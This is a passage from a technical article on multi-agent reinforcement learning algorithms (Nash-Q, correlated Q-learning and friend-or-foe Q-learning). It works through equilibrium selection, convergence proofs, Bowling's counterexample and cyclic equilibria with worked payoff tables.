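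In the two-goal game, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start, four moves away. With a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for a collision and γ = 0.99, arriving on the fourth move is worth 0.99³ × 100 = 97.0. The game has several equilibria because several pairs of routes take both agents to their goals in four moves without a collision. All of them are worth 97.0 to both agents, and Hu and Wellman report that there is only one equilibrium Q-function. Agents that expect different pairs of routes may still collide, but they agree on the values to back up.

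In the shared-goal game, both agents are trying to reach the middle square of the top row. A barrier above each starting square lets an agent through only half the time. The middle square of the bottom row has no barrier above it, so both agents would like to step there first, but they collide if both try.

Suppose agent 1 takes the middle and agent 2 tries the barrier. Agent 1 arrives on its third move, which is worth 0.99² × 100 = 98.0. Agent 2 arrives at the same time if it gets through at once. Otherwise it is a step behind and the game ends without it, so its prospects are worth 49.0. Once the values have settled on this arrangement, the stage game at the start is as follows, with agent 1 picking the row:

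| | Middle | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle** | 96.0, 47.5 | 98.0, 49.0 |
| **Barrier** | 49.0, 98.0 | 73.3, 61.1 |

If both go for the middle, agent 1 loses 1 in the collision and returns to the start, which it values at 98.0, so the collision is worth −1 + 0.99 × 98.0 = 96.0 to it. Agent 1 therefore prefers the middle whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2's best response is the barrier. These choices form the table's only equilibrium, so further backups don't change the values.

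Reversing the roles gives a second equilibrium Q-function. In the third equilibrium, both agents try to move to the middle about 97% of the time, so they usually collide and start again, and the game's value to each is only about 49.4. With these values, the stage game has all three equilibria, so the agents keep these values only if they keep selecting the mixed equilibrium.

Hu and Wellman found that Nash-Q converged consistently in the two-goal game but sometimes failed to converge in the shared-goal game, which has three equilibrium Q-functions. One would expect this difference from the selection problem, although two games are a small sample. The stage games in both violated the conditions of their convergence proof, so Nash-Q can converge in practice even when those conditions don't hold.

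Zehfroosh and Tanner's Delayed Nash Q-learning, a variant of Nash-Q, changes its estimates less often. It starts with the highest possible values and updates an estimate only after a joint action has occurred a set number of times, and only if the new evidence is lower by a clear margin, so the values can only fall. They proved that, with high probability, there is a limit on the number of steps in which the agents' strategies fall short of the equilibrium values by more than a small margin. However, the proof relies on the same restrictive conditions as the one for Nash-Q.

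Hu and Wellman compared Nash-Q with a single-agent Q-learning method by training the agents first and then testing what they had learned. In both games, agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q. When at least one of the two agents used Nash-Q, both did better than when both used single-agent Q-learning. Hu and Wellman also built an online version that balances exploration with exploitation while it learns, which improved performance further.

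The partner may benefit from Nash-Q's steadiness. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, observe that once an agent has converged, the others can adapt to a stationary opponent. They paired several learning algorithms in all 57 structurally different two-by-two games in which each agent strictly ranks the four outcomes and no outcome is best for both. Each run had 100,000 repetitions. Nash-Q had the highest convergence rate, because once it knows the payoffs it always plays the same equilibrium strategy, even if another strategy would give it a higher payoff. However, the final payoffs of all the algorithms were very similar. The advantage in the grid games may therefore come partly from the games themselves, where agents can do well together if they keep out of each other's way.

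### Correlated Q-learning

In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated Q-learning as another answer to the selection problem. It uses the shared update, but its solution operator returns the value of a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

A correlated equilibrium allows agents to coordinate their random choices, which are independent in a Nash equilibrium. A mediator could, for example, draw a joint action from a known probability distribution and privately tell each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying, given what it has been told and assuming that the others obey. A traffic light works similarly, since a driver who sees green knows that the cross traffic sees red.

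In the A–B game, the mediator can toss a coin and tell both agents to play A or both to play B. An agent that hears "A" knows that the other has heard "A" too, so it would lose its payoff by disobeying. Each agent's expected payoff is 1.5, more than twice its payoff in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the recommendations are independent.

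The larger set of equilibria is easier to search. Let w, x, y and z be the probabilities of the joint actions A–A, A–B, B–A and B–B, with the row agent's action first. Obedience requires that

- 2w ≥ x, so that the row agent obeys when told A,
- z ≥ 2y, so that the row agent obeys when told B,
- w ≥ 2y, so that the column agent obeys when told A,
- 2z ≥ x, so that the column agent obeys when told B.

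The left-hand side of each line is what the agent gets by obeying, and the right-hand side is what it would get by switching, both weighted by how often the situation arises. The four probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. All these conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the best solution for any linear objective. For a Nash equilibrium, w would also have to equal the product of the two agents' probabilities of playing A, and the other three probabilities would have to be similar products, which makes the conditions nonlinear. The lecture slides *Multiagent Learning II* pair correlated equilibria with linear programming and Nash equilibria with quadratic programming.

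More equilibria also mean more to choose from, and Greenwald and Hall made the choice explicit by giving the linear program an objective. They tried four:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest payoff.
- The republican rule maximises the highest payoff.
- The libertarian rule has each agent maximise its own payoff.

In the A–B game, only the egalitarian rule gives a single solution, a fair coin toss between A–A and B–B that is worth 1.5 to each agent. Under the utilitarian rule, A–A, B–B and every lottery between them tie at a total of 3. The republican rule leaves a tie between A–A and B–B. Under the libertarian rule, the agents again fail to coordinate, because the row agent picks A–A and the column agent picks B–B, and both get 0.

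A fair coin toss that is an equilibrium in a one-shot game also may not be one when play continues. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin in the shared-goal game to decide who takes the middle, and tosses again after every collision. The start is then worth the average of 98.0 and 49.0, or 73.5, to each agent. An agent told to try the barrier expects 49.0 if it obeys. If it steps into the middle, it collides, loses 1 and gets another toss, which is worth −1 + 0.99 × 73.5 = 71.8. The loser of the toss therefore does better by colliding, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium, although it would be one if the agents could not start again.

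Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) report in *Correlated Q-Learning* that the algorithm learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard test bed of Markov games. They proved that certain variants converge in zero-sum games and in common-interest games, where all agents receive the same rewards. For the games in between, which Nash-Q was designed for, their evidence was experimental.

The algorithm still requires a lot of coordination. To solve the same linear program, the agents must all know everyone's payoffs and use the same objective and tie-breaking rule, or a central computer must solve it for them. They also need a shared random signal when they act. If both agents in the A–B game know that the solution is a fair coin toss but each tosses its own coin, they match only half the time and their expected payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

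## What does friend-or-foe Q-learning gain from knowing who is a friend?

Nash-Q and correlated Q-learning both require each agent to know everyone's payoffs and to select the same equilibrium as the others. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, proposed an algorithm that learns its values without meeting either requirement. The learner receives a label in advance for each of the other agents, friend or foe, and the labels determine the solution operator. Littman wanted a simpler algorithm that converges under weaker conditions than Nash-Q, whose strict conditions prompted the work, according to *Rational and Convergent Model-Free Adaptive Learning for Team Markov Games* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2007).

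### The two operators

A friend, in this algorithm, is an agent that does whatever is best for the learner. Friend-Q therefore backs up the largest payoff in the learner's own table:

Valᵢ(Q(s′)) = max Qᵢ(s′, a₁, …, aₙ)

where the maximum runs over all joint actions. A foe does whatever is worst for the learner, so foe-Q backs up the maximin value of the same table:

Valᵢ(Q(s′)) = max_π min_b Σₐ π(a) Qᵢ(s′, a, b)

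where π is a mixed strategy of the learner, a is one of its actions, and b is a joint action of all the others. This is the calculation from minimax-Q, and the same linear program solves it. In a general-sum game, however, the others may have no wish to minimise the learner's payoff.

In the A–B game from the discussion of Nash-Q, the two agents get (2, 1) if both play A, (1, 2) if both play B, and nothing otherwise. Friend-Q gives the row agent a value of 2, its payoff when both play A. If the row agent plays A with probability p, it earns 2p against A and 1 − p against B. These are equal at p = 1/3, so foe-Q gives it a value of 2/3.

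Neither calculation uses the column agent's payoffs, so each learner keeps one Q-table, whereas a Nash-Q agent in a two-player game keeps two. The learner still has to see the other agents' actions, but not their rewards. It also doesn't have to choose between equilibria while it learns, because a table has only one maximum value and one maximin value, even if several strategies achieve them.

### Friends and foes in the same game

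With three or more agents, some may be friends and others foes. The mixed operator assumes that the friends work together to maximise the learner's payoff and that the foes work together to minimise it:

Valᵢ(Q(s′)) = max_π min_y Σₓ π(x) Qᵢ(s′, x, y)

Here x is a joint action of the learner and its friends, π is a probability distribution over these joint actions, and y is a joint action of the foes. This reduces to friend-Q when there are no foes and to foe-Q when there are no friends.

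Suppose two friends and one foe each choose A or B, and the friends get 1 if they match each other and differ from the foe. If the friends toss one coin to decide whether both play A or both play B, they win half the time whatever the foe does. If each friend tosses its own coin, they win a quarter of the time, which is the most that independent strategies can guarantee. The friends can therefore guarantee the operator's value of 1/2 only if they share a random signal that the foe cannot see.

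*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) studies games in which this division into friends and foes is accurate. The members of a team have identical interests, and together they gain exactly what a single adversary loses.

### Coordination and adversarial equilibria

Littman described two kinds of Nash equilibrium, one to suit each label:

- In a coordination equilibrium, every agent gets the highest payoff that any joint action could give it.
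- In an adversarial equilibrium, no agent becomes worse off if the others change their strategies.

Friend-Q learns the values of a coordination equilibrium if the game has one, and foe-Q does the same for an adversarial equilibrium. Zehfroosh and Tanner use the names "global optimal" and "saddle point" for conditions very similar to these two equilibria.

Hu and Wellman's two-goal grid game has a coordination equilibrium because both agents can reach their goals in four moves, the fewest possible. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is adversarial. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also adversarial, because a defector can only gain from the other agent switching to cooperation. Foe-Q therefore learns correct equilibrium values in zero-sum games and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

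A game can also have both a coordination equilibrium and an adversarial one. In the coordination game that pays each agent 10 for a match, A–A is a coordination equilibrium. It is an adversarial equilibrium for both agents to choose by coin toss, since each then expects 5 whatever the other does. Friend-Q learns 10 and foe-Q learns 5, and each is the value of one of these equilibria. In such a game, the label helps decide which equilibrium the agents end up in.

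The A–B game has neither a coordination equilibrium nor an adversarial equilibrium. No cell pays 2 to both agents, and in each of the game's three equilibria an agent can lose if the other changes its strategy. The learned values are therefore only bounds. The friend value of 2 is the most the row agent could get, and the foe value of 2/3 is what it can guarantee by playing A a third of the time. If both agents use foe-Q, each earns exactly 2/3, but they are not in equilibrium. The column agent plays A two thirds of the time, so the row agent could double its payoff to 4/3 by always playing A.

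### What a wrong label costs

The next table shows the reward the row agent receives in the A–B game, depending on how it labels the column agent and what the column agent does.

| Row agent's algorithm | Value it learns | Payoff if the other plays A | Payoff if the other plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q (always plays A) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Foe-Q (plays A with probability 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

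If the row agent trusts wrongly, it gets 0 instead of the 2 it expected. If it is wrongly suspicious when the other agent was willing to play A, it gets 4/3 less than it could have, and it never finds out because its payoff is what it expected.

Friend-Q can fail even when both agents use it. In the shared-goal grid game, only one agent can take the free middle square at the start. Two friend-Q learners each value the start at 98.0 because each assumes that the other will give way. If they then act on these values without exploring, both repeatedly step towards the middle, collide and return to the start. With a penalty of 1 for each collision and γ = 0.99, each agent's discounted return is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

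Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, found a similar failure in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents got a reward of 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. After 300,000 training steps, two friend-Q learners always defected. An agent gets its highest reward when it defects and its "friend" cooperates, so with γ = 0.9 friend-Q's value for the game is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The agents actually get 10 each, and would have got 30 each by cooperating.

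In the same study, five agents shared a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent requested up to 50 tons, and whatever remained then doubled, up to the lake's capacity. If almost nothing remained, the fish never recovered. Each agent could safely take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the twelve-month test. Friend-Q values another joint action more highly, in which the learner takes 50 tons every month and the others take nothing. The trained agents requested 42.4 tons each on average, emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each.

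Friend-Q fails in these games because it maximizes over joint actions that include those in which the others sacrifice themselves. Kant-Q, which Bharadwaj and colleagues propose, considers only the joint actions in which all agents do the same thing. It learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the fishery it learned the sustainable catch of 10 tons, but only when the agents shared a random seed and so explored the same actions together. When they explored independently, the lake lasted 5.4 months on average. Kant-Q also requires a symmetric game, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it neither detects nor punishes an agent that always defects.

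Too much suspicion does its clearest damage in games where cooperation is risky:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | −10, 2 |
| **B** | 2, −10 | 2, 2 |

Foe-Q plays B, which guarantees 2, so two foe-Q learners stay at B even though both would prefer A–A. Ordinary Q-learning can also settle on B, because A averages 0 and B averages 2 while the partner is still choosing at random. Friend-Q plays A, because it stores the value of A–A separately and the partner's early mistakes don't lower it. When both agents correctly label each other as friends, each gets 10 instead of 2. If the partner is not a friend-Q learner and plays B, the friend-Q agent gets −10. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies no-conflict games like this one, in which the agents agree on the best outcome, and notes that friend-Q is sure to find the best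 equilibrium of a matrix game if only one equilibrium is best.

### When several joint actions are equally good

Even real friends can fail to coordinate if more than one joint action has the maximum value. Melo and Ribeiro give an example with three players who always receive the same reward and each choose a, b or c. They get 10 if all three choose the same action, 5 if all three choose different ones, and −20 otherwise. Friend-Q correctly learns that the game is worth 10, but aaa, bbb and ccc all reach this value. If two players aim for aaa and the third for bbb, they get −20. If each player picks one of the three at random, they all agree one time in nine and all differ two times in nine, so their average payoff is −11.1.

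Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that the original friend-Q has no way to choose among such ties. They solve this by having the agents share an order over the joint actions. If the order puts aaa first, every player chooses a. The designer can build the order in, or the agents can agree on one before they start. If the agents' rewards and initial Q-values are identical, their Q-tables stay identical, so they all have the same ties to break. Bab and Brafman tested a further version in which the agents also explore in unison, always trying the joint action they have tried least.

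Melo and Ribeiro wanted coordination to emerge from play instead. They combined Q-learning with biased adaptive play, a method by Xiaofeng Wang and Tuomas Sandholm that works as follows:

1. The agents replace the stage game with a simpler one that pays 1 for each optimal joint action and 0 for everything else.
2. Each agent remembers the last m joint actions in that state and draws K of them at random.
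3. If the sample contains an optimal joint action, and the other agents played their parts of one such action throughout the sample, the agent plays its own part of it.
4. Otherwise it plays a best response to how often the others chose each action in the sample.

The random samples keep the agents from repeating the same mismatch forever. Once the Q-values are right, the agents coordinate with probability 1 in the long run if m is at least K(n + 2), where n is the number of agents. For example, three agents that draw samples of two need to remember at least ten plays. The method resolves ties without a prearranged order, but all the agents have to follow it.

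### How many games fit a label?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, suggest viewing friend-or-foe Q-learning as two algorithms for two special classes of game. They acknowledge that coordination equilibria also exist outside games with identical rewards, and adversarial equilibria outside zero-sum games, but they find it hard to think of natural examples. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the risky game above are both examples, so the objection is too strong for games with a single state. It is more convincing for Markov games, where one set of policies must meet the condition in every state. For example, the shared-goal grid game has no coordination equilibrium because two agents want the same square on their first move.

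Many agents are also neither friends nor foes. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (2018) adds the indifferent agent, which keeps to a fixed strategy whatever the learner does. Suppose the column agent in the A–B game always plays A half the time. The row agent's best response is to play A every time, which earns 1 on average. Friend-Q also plays A but estimates its value as 2, and foe-Q earns only 2/3 on average. Ordinary Q-learning would learn both the best action and its correct value.

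An agent can sometimes find out whether others are reacting to it. *Modeling Friends and Foes* illustrates this with four two-armed slot machines, playing each for 1,000 rounds under each of two strategies. On one machine, the average rewards are the same under both strategies, so that machine appears indifferent to how it is played. The averages differ on the other three. Friend-or-foe Q-learning includes no such test and takes the friend or foe label as given.

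Littman had hoped to deal with general-sum games soon after his 1994 paper. In his 2019 retrospective, he called the general-sum case extremely subtle and wrote that it was still unclear whether it "can be meaningfully solved".

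## When are these algorithms guaranteed to converge, and to what?

All these algorithms share one update, so whether they converge depends mainly on the solution operator. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári gave a general convergence argument in 1996 and extended it in 1999. Their model, which they called a generalized Markov decision process, allows other operators where an MDP has a maximum. The argument proves convergence for minimax-Q, friend-Q and foe-Q, but not for Nash-Q, which needs much stronger conditions.

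### Why repeated backups settle down

Suppose for now that the agents know the rewards and the transition probabilities. They can then recompute all their Q-values at once, replacing each Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) with

Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) + γ · Σ T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′) Valᵢ(Q(s′))

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is the shared update without the sampling noise.

Let d be the largest difference between two sets of Q-values in any cell. The rewards and transitions are the same for both sets, so after one backup the results can differ only through Valᵢ(Q(s′)). The operator Valᵢ is a non-expansion if payoffs that differ by at most d always give values that differ by at most d. In that case, the average over next states also differs by at most d, and the discount factor reduces this bound to γd.

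The backup is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of Q-values closer together by a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem (1922) therefore guarantees that the backup leaves exactly one set of Q-values, Q*, unchanged, and that repeated backups approach Q* from any starting point. At γ = 0.9, the largest error falls to less than a tenth of its original size after 22 backups.

### Maximum and maximin are non-expansions

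Let P and Q be two payoff tables for the same agent that differ by at most d in every cell.

For the maximum, let x be the joint action with the highest payoff in P. Then

max P = P(x) ≤ Q(x) + d ≤ max Q + d.

Exchanging the two tables gives max Q ≤ max P + d, so the maxima differ by at most d.

For the maximin value, written val, let π be a maximin strategy for P. Against any opponent action o,

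Σₐ π(a) Q(a, o) ≥ Σₐ π(a) P(a, o) − d ≥ val P − d.

The first step holds because a weighted average of differences of at most d is at most d. The strategy π therefore guarantees at least val P − d in Q, so val Q ≥ val P − d. Swapping P and Q again completes the proof. The same proof covers the mixed friend-and-foe operator if joint actions of the learner and its friends replace a and joint actions of the foes replace o.

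The Up–Down game that illustrated minimax-Q has payoffs of 4 and 0 for Up and 1 and 3 for Down, and its value is 2. Changing the 4 to 4.1 raises the value by about 0.016, well within the permitted 0.1.

### From backups to samples

A learner sees only one next state at a time, so its update target is a noisy sample that, given the current Q-values, equals the backup on average. If no Q-value is off by more than D, the average targets are off by at most γD, so the errors in the estimates shrink towards γD, then towards γ²D, and so on. The proof makes this precise for games with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, if the learning rates decay suitably and the agents keep exploring.

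The learning rates used at each cell must sum to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A rate of 1/k at a cell's k-th update meets both requirements. If the rates were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they would sum to only 1, and about 29% of the initial guess would remain in the estimate forever. With a constant rate, noise would keep moving the estimate. For example, if a joint action ends the game and gives a reward of 0 or 10 on a coin toss, the estimate at α = 0.1 keeps fluctuating around 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.1. With a rate of 1/k, the standard deviation is 0.05 after 10,000 updates.

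Littman's schedule in the soccer experiment does not strictly meet the convergence conditions, because learning rates that shrink by a constant factor at every step have a finite sum, however long training lasts. But over the million steps he ran, the rates summed to about 11 per cell on average, which is enough to erase a cell's initial value almost completely. The sum was much smaller for cells the players rarely visited.

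The exploration condition requires every joint action to occur infinitely often in every state, which depends on the opponent as well as the learner. Bowling and Veloso stress that minimax-Q converges even if the opponent never settles on an equilibrium, as long as the opponent keeps trying all its actions. If a minimax-Q learner trained only against a hand-built soccer player that always made the same move in a given state, four fifths of the Q-table entries would keep their initial values.

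Self-play makes it easy to meet the condition that every joint action be tried infinitely often. Littman's soccer players chose at random among five actions 20% of the time, so each action had a probability of at least 4%, and each joint action a probability of at least 1 in 625. Agents that gradually stop exploring have to do so more slowly than a single Q-learner. Suppose two agents each explore with probability 1/t on the t-th visit to a state. Each will explore infinitely often, but they explore on the same visit with probability only 1/t², so the expected number of such visits is about 1.6 in total. A joint action that neither agent currently favours may then occur only a few times, or never. A probability of 1/√t is enough, because the agents then explore together with probability 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity.

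### What the learner has when the values converge

Minimax-Q converges to the minimax values of the Markov game. Its strategy may keep changing if several strategies are equally good, but this does little harm. If all Q-values are within d of the correct ones, the strategy loses at most 2d per round, because the Q-values may be up to d too high for what this strategy guarantees and up to d too low for what another would. The loss over the whole game is at most 2d/(1 − γ), or 20d at γ = 0.9, so an error of 0.01 in the soccer Q-values could reduce the total payoff by at most 0.2 points.

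Friend-Q and foe-Q converge in every general-sum game, because each uses only the learner's own Q-table and an operator that is a non-expansion. The values converge even if the game lacks a coordination equilibrium (for friend-Q) or an adversarial one (for foe-Q), but they are then only bounds on what the learner can expect.

The same reasoning explains why Greenwald and colleagues could prove convergence for variants of correlated Q-learning in zero-sum and common-interest games. In a two-player zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium has the minimax value. In a common-interest game, the utilitarian rule picks the joint action with the highest payoff. The operator therefore reduces to the minimax value in the first case and the maximum in the second.

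### Why the Nash operator is different

The value of a Nash equilibrium can jump when the payoffs barely change. In the next game, two agents each choose C or D, and x is the payoff for playing D against C:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **D** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

If x = 3.01, D is better than C whatever the other agent does. The only equilibrium is D–D, so the value is 1 for each agent. If x = 2.99, C is the best response to C, so C–C is also an equilibrium. If the agents select the best equilibrium, the value is 3 for each agent. A change of 0.02 in the payoffs therefore changes the value by 2, which is 100 times the maximum for a non-expansion. At γ = 0.9, the backed-up value of an earlier state changes by 1.8.

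The agents could select the worst equilibrium instead, which would make the value 1 for both payoffs. But if x stays at 2.99 and the payoff for playing C against D rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the value jumps from 1 to 3, because D–D stops being an equilibrium and only C–C remains. Every selection rule produces a jump somewhere between a game whose only equilibrium is D–D and one whose only equilibrium is C–C. A mixed equilibrium also exists while both of these do, but selecting it doesn't avoid a jump, because its value starts near 3 and falls to 1.

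If the true value of x is 2.99 and a learner's estimate of it varies between 2.98 and 3.01, the learner will sometimes back up 3 and sometimes 1.

### Hu and Wellman's lemma and Bowling's counterexample

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Wellman (1998) proved that their algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium under specified conditions. They recommended it for games with a unique equilibrium and advised combining it with other learning techniques when there are several. Their proof relied on a lemma that each update brings the Q-values closer to the equilibrium Q-values by at least the factor γ. To rule out jumps, they assumed that every stage game, both during learning and at the end, has a global optimum or a saddle point. These are the coordination and adversarial equilibria of friend-or-foe Q-learning, applied to a single stage game. At a global optimum, every agent gets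 its highest possible payoff, and at a saddle point, no agent loses if the other changes its strategy.

Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the lemma is false under this assumption. In his counterexample, the game passes from a state with no choices and no reward to a state where two agents play a matrix game, and then ends. The table gives the matrix game's payoffs when Bowling's parameter ε is 0.1, with the row agent's payoff first.

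| Joint action | True payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Up, Right | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Down, Left | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Down, Right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Each estimate is off by 0.1. With the true payoffs, the equilibrium is Down–Right, a saddle point worth 0.9 to each agent. With the estimated payoffs, it is Up–Left, a global optimum worth 1.1. At γ = 0.9, the earlier state therefore gets a value of 0.99 instead of 0.81. By the lemma, the difference should be at most 0.09, but it is 0.18, which is larger than the original error.

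The C–D game also meets the 1998 assumption, since D–D is a saddle point at x = 3.01 and C–C is a global optimum at x = 2.99. It shows that the violation can be far larger than a factor of two.

The two examples refute the argument that every update must reduce the error. The proof overlooked a case in which the equilibrium of the true game is a saddle point while that of the estimated game is a global optimum. Neither example proves that Nash-Q fails to converge. It does converge in Bowling's game, because the game ends with the matrix game and the agents learn its payoffs directly from their rewards.

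### What the corrected theorem requires

Bowling repaired the lemma by requiring that all stage games, both during learning and under the final Q-values, have a global optimum, or that all of them have a saddle point. Hu and Wellman's 2003 convergence theorem has a similar condition and also requires the agents to use that equilibrium in every update. Otherwise, in a game that has both, such as the coordination game, agents could switch between its values of 10 and 5, which would bring the jumps back.

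With this condition, the proof reduces to the earlier one. A global optimum gives each agent the maximum of its own table. At a saddle point, an agent's equilibrium strategy guarantees it the equilibrium payoff, and no other strategy can guarantee more because the opponent's equilibrium strategy prevents it. The agent's value is therefore the maximin value of its own table. So wherever the theorem applies, Nash-Q backs up the same values as friend-Q or foe-Q, which need neither the other agents' rewards nor an equilibrium solver. Nash-Q's possible advantage is in handling other games, which the theorem does not cover.

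Two kinds of game meet the condition automatically. If the agents always receive the same reward and start from the same Q-values, their Q-tables stay identical, so the best cell is always a global optimum. If the game is zero-sum and the two Q-tables start as negatives of each other, they stay that way, so every equilibrium is a saddle point.

Elsewhere the condition is hard to satisfy. The A–B game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. The shared-goal grid game has no global optimum, and the equilibrium in which agent 1 takes the middle is not a saddle point either, because agent 1's payoff would drop from 98.0 to 96.0 if agent 2 also moved to the middle.

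Even when a game has a global optimum, the Q-tables produced during learning can lack one. Suppose a one-step game gives rewards of (2, 2) for A–A, (0, 1) for A–B, (1, 0) for B–A and (0, 0) for B–B. The Q-values start at 0, and the agents happen to try A–B and B–A before A–A. Each agent's highest Q-value is then for a different joint action, so the table has no global optimum until the agents try A–A.

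Bowling concluded that the stronger assumption restricts the games to which the result applies, and he thought these limits prevent a real guarantee of convergence. Q-values that meet the condition now may not meet it after the next update, and all of them must be of the same kind as the final values, which are unknown. Nobody can check this before learning starts. However, the two-goal grid game showed that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bowling also pointed out that some general-sum games are easy, including fully collaborative games and games that can be solved by repeatedly eliminating actions that are worse whatever the other players do.

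Bowling and Veloso object to learning first and choosing an equilibrium afterwards, because the choice in one state affects the values of all the states that lead to it, and because the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. If a game passes through 20 states, each with a two-action coordination game, there are already 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to choose a matching action in every state.

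### Games whose Q-values do not determine an equilibrium

Even if an algorithm finds the Q-values of an equilibrium, those values may not be enough to play it. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves this using a game with two states and γ = 3/4. Agent 1 chooses in state 1 and agent 2 in state 2, and the agent choosing can keep the turn or send it to the other.

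| State | Action | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent 1 chooses) | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (agent 1 chooses) | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 chooses) | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 chooses) | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always keeps the turn gets 1 per round, which is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. No pair of deterministic policies that depend only on the state is an equilibrium:

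- If agent 1 always sends, agent 2 prefers to send, which is worth 5.14 to it in state 2.
- If agent 2 always sends, agent 1 prefers to keep, since sending earns it nothing.
- If agent 1 always keeps, agent 2 also prefers to keep, since it would get nothing after sending.
- If agent 2 always keeps, agent 1 prefers to send, which is worth 9 to it.

Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games, pronounced "nasty", because they have no stationary deterministic equilibrium. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. The agents' need for randomness here is surprising because they take turns and have nothing to hide from each other. Every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium. In this game, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12 at that equilibrium.

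The Q-values of this equilibrium are as follows:

| State and action | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

Agent 1 gets 4 in state 1 whether it keeps or sends, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the stage game. Only a probability of 2/3 keeps agent 2 indifferent in state 2, and the table does not contain that number.

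The Q-values do not determine the equilibrium either. If agent 2's two zero rewards become 0.5, agent 1 must send with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, but all eight Q-values stay the same. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium, so an agent cannot tell from exact Q-values which of the two games it is playing. In the example, the value of state 1 to agent 2 is 16/3 with the original rewards and 14/3 with the changed ones, so storing state values along with Q-values might solve the problem. At the time they knew of no algorithm that did so.

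### Cyclic equilibria

Backups in this game don't settle down. In a turn-taking game, the Nash and correlated operators both simply pick the action with the highest value for the agent whose turn it is, so a better selection rule doesn't help. Starting from values of 0, the chosen actions soon repeat every five backups. Each backup adds one more round before the rounds already computed, so the agents play the policies in reverse order:

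| Round | Agent 1 in state 1 | Agent 2 in state 2 | Value of state 1 to agent 1 | Value of state 2 to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 2 | Keep | Keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 3 | Keep | Send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 4 | Send | Send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 5 | Send | Keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |

After round 5 the agents return to round 1. Play soon settles into a loop in which agent 1 sends the turn, agent 2 keeps it for three rounds, and agent 2 then sends it back. Neither agent can gain by deviating in any round. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies whatever the others have done. In every round, each agent expects more in its own state than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium. The agents need a common clock because they must all know which round of the cycle they are in.

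With the utilitarian rule, the backups provably lead to a cyclic correlated equilibrium in every NoSDE game and never converge to the values of the stationary equilibrium. Friend and foe values do converge in these games, but to deterministic policies that are neither stationary nor cyclic equilibria. In the game above, two friend-Q agents always send. Agent 1 expects 9 because it assumes agent 2 will keep the turn, but it gets nothing. Two foe-Q agents always keep, although agent 1 could get 9 instead of 4 by sending.

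These results concern backups with known rewards and transitions. A learner with a small learning rate averages over many targets, so its Q-values might converge in games where full backups cycle, but they still would not determine what to play.

To find out how common the problem is, Zinkevich and colleagues generated random games with deterministic transitions, rewards from 0 to 99 and γ = 0.75. In turn-taking games with two to five states, the backups converged to a cycle of at most 100 policies 99.99% of the time. When they did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% of the games had no deterministic one, and in the rest one existed but the backups did not reach it. In 26% of simultaneous-move games with ten states and three actions per agent, none of the operators they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. Failures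 became more frequent as the number of states grew, since a larger game has more places for a cycle to start.

### The guarantees side by side

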